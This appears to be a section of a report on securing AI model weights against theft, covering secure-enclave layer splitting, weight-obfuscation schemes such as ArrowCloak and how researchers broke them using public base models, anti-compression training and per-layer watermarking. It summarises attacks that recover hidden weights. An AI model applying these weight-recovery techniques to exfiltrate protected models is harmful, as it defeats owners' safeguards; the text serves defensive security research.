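In the simplest arrangement, a few layers stay inside the protected environment and the rest run unprotected on the graphics card. A thief who needs only one layer can take any of the exposed ones. Even one who takes them all still lacks the hidden layers, and how much that matters depends on which layers the defender hid. The clone experiments by Huang and colleagues support hiding the first layers.

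A public base model can weaken this protection, because an attacker who has it can start the hidden layers from nearly correct weights instead of the random ones that Huang and colleagues' attacker had to use. One of the systems that Wang and colleagues attacked, SOTER, keeps 20% of a model's weight matrices inside the secure area and lightly disguises the others. The model they copied was a version of GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The rebuilt copy was 94.7% accurate, compared with the 95.0% an attacker could reach if all the weights were unprotected.

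### Disguised weights outside the hardware

Other schemes disguise almost all the weights and move them to the graphics card, for example by shuffling the columns of each matrix and multiplying them by secret factors. The card does the heavy multiplication on the disguised matrix, and the secure area then corrects the result with little computation.

Wang and colleagues tested five such schemes on image and language models that had been fine-tuned from public ones, and all five failed. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an attacker can use the public model to work out most of what the disguise hides. An attacker who had the disguised weights and a small amount of labelled data built copies that were, on average, 1.67 times as accurate as copies built from the victim model's answers alone. With undisguised weights, the figure was 1.70.

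The researchers proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which also adds varying amounts of one secret vector to all the columns. It reduced their attack's accuracy to 1.10 times that of copies made from answers alone. The table shows how many milliseconds ArrowCloak takes per input on a desktop computer.

| Arrangement | ViT-Base | GPT-2 Base | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the secure area | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
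| Split, weights disguised with ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| Split, weights not disguised | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak made the split model 42% to 50% slower, but the model was still 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in the secure area.

Liu and colleagues broke the remedy about a year later. They found that using the same secret vector for every column leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. With only the public model and the disguised weights, they rebuilt three classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

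They also rejected the argument that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. To support that claim, Wang and colleagues would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Wang and colleagues only rewrote their scheme to resemble the problem, which doesn't rule out an easier way to break it.

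More secret vectors make the attack less effective. On a task with two possible answers, the rebuilt copy of a BERT model agreed with the original 95.5% of the time when the disguise used 64 vectors and 48% when it used 512. Random guessing would give about 48%, so the theft failed in practice, although Liu and colleagues could still undo nearly all of the shuffling. But each added vector makes the correction take more work. BERT's lists have 768 numbers, and for a 768 by 768 matrix, correcting for 512 vectors takes about a third more arithmetic than doing the original multiplication inside the secure area, so the disguise no longer saves work.

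Similar schemes for publishing weights without secure hardware have had the same problem. TaylorMLP replaces some feed-forward weights with numbers calculated from them, which is meant to hide the originals while still letting users run the model, though slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered at least 99.7% of the hidden weights in six models, for 22 cents or less per model. They call for formal definitions of security that a scheme must meet before anyone relies on it.

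More recent proposals aim for stronger guarantees. *Amulet* (2025) claims to prove mathematically that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The protected model takes up to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected model on a graphics card. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) derives a common form for many existing disguises, develops a systematic attack on it, and adds two new components meant to fix the weaknesses. After ArrowCloak, other researchers need to test such claims by trying to break the defenses.

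The attacks by Wang and Liu and their colleagues depend on a public model related to the secret one. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple disguises may still work for a model trained from scratch. They are a poor defence for a lightly fine-tuned public model, where a single stolen layer is most likely to be useful.

### Making the weights harder to compress

Because compression relies on patterns that many weights share, Brown and colleagues tried to train such patterns out of a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarity between the rows of each weight matrix:

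penalty = sum of (covariance of row i and row j)², over all pairs of different rows

The covariance is large when two rows tend to rise and fall together, and zero when they are unrelated. Training pushes it towards zero while also optimizing for good predictions.

The gain was only 3% to 10%, and although the results were noisy, it was most consistent for the smallest copies. Brown and colleagues measured the gain by the error in the compressed weights and don't report how well a thief could repair the copies. Even if the compressed file became 10% larger, the 188-day theft in their earlier example would take 207 days, and the chance of going unnoticed would fall only from 83% to 81%.

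Removing more patterns from the weights may not help much, because the errors of the best one-bit methods are already close to the limit for completely unrelated weights. If every remaining pattern were removed, a thief would need at most about a third of a bit more per weight for the same error. A thief who takes one exact layer doesn't need compression, so this wouldn't affect them.

### Marking each layer

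Brown and colleagues tested three defences and think marking is the most promising. The defender uses a layer's weights to hide a record of when and where that copy was in use. If the copy turns up elsewhere, the defender can read the record and work out which server the copy came from. Marking can help a company find the breach and support a legal case, but it doesn't prevent theft.

The record has 128 bits. An error-correcting code adds check bits so that the defender can still read the record after some bits have changed. The method then spreads each bit over many randomly chosen weights, raising some slightly and lowering others in a secret pattern. To read a bit, the defender compares the weights with that bit's pattern and adds up the results. The small changes for that bit accumulate, while the ordinary variation in the weights mostly cancels out. The method also adjusts the changes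 to affect the model's predictions as little as possible.

Computing a mark took about 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, a server could mark all 28 layers of a small model in about three seconds and renew the marks regularly. Each layer would carry its own record, even if it were stolen alone. If a thief collected layers over several weeks, the dates and servers recorded in the marks would show how the theft had progressed.

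The researchers fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens to test how durable the mark is. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the code recovered the record without error. They marked only one matrix, in the feed-forward part of the last layer, and assumed that other layers would behave similarly.

The test involved much less training than a thief would probably do. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens to repair a compressed model, more than 800 times as many as in the test, and training an untrained host around a stolen layer takes far more. They don't report whether the mark survives heavy compression and didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that merging a model with others can make watermarks ineffective.

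The defender also needs access to the suspect weights to read the mark. A thief who publishes or sells the stolen layer exposes it to inspection, but one who runs the finished model privately may never reveal the weights.
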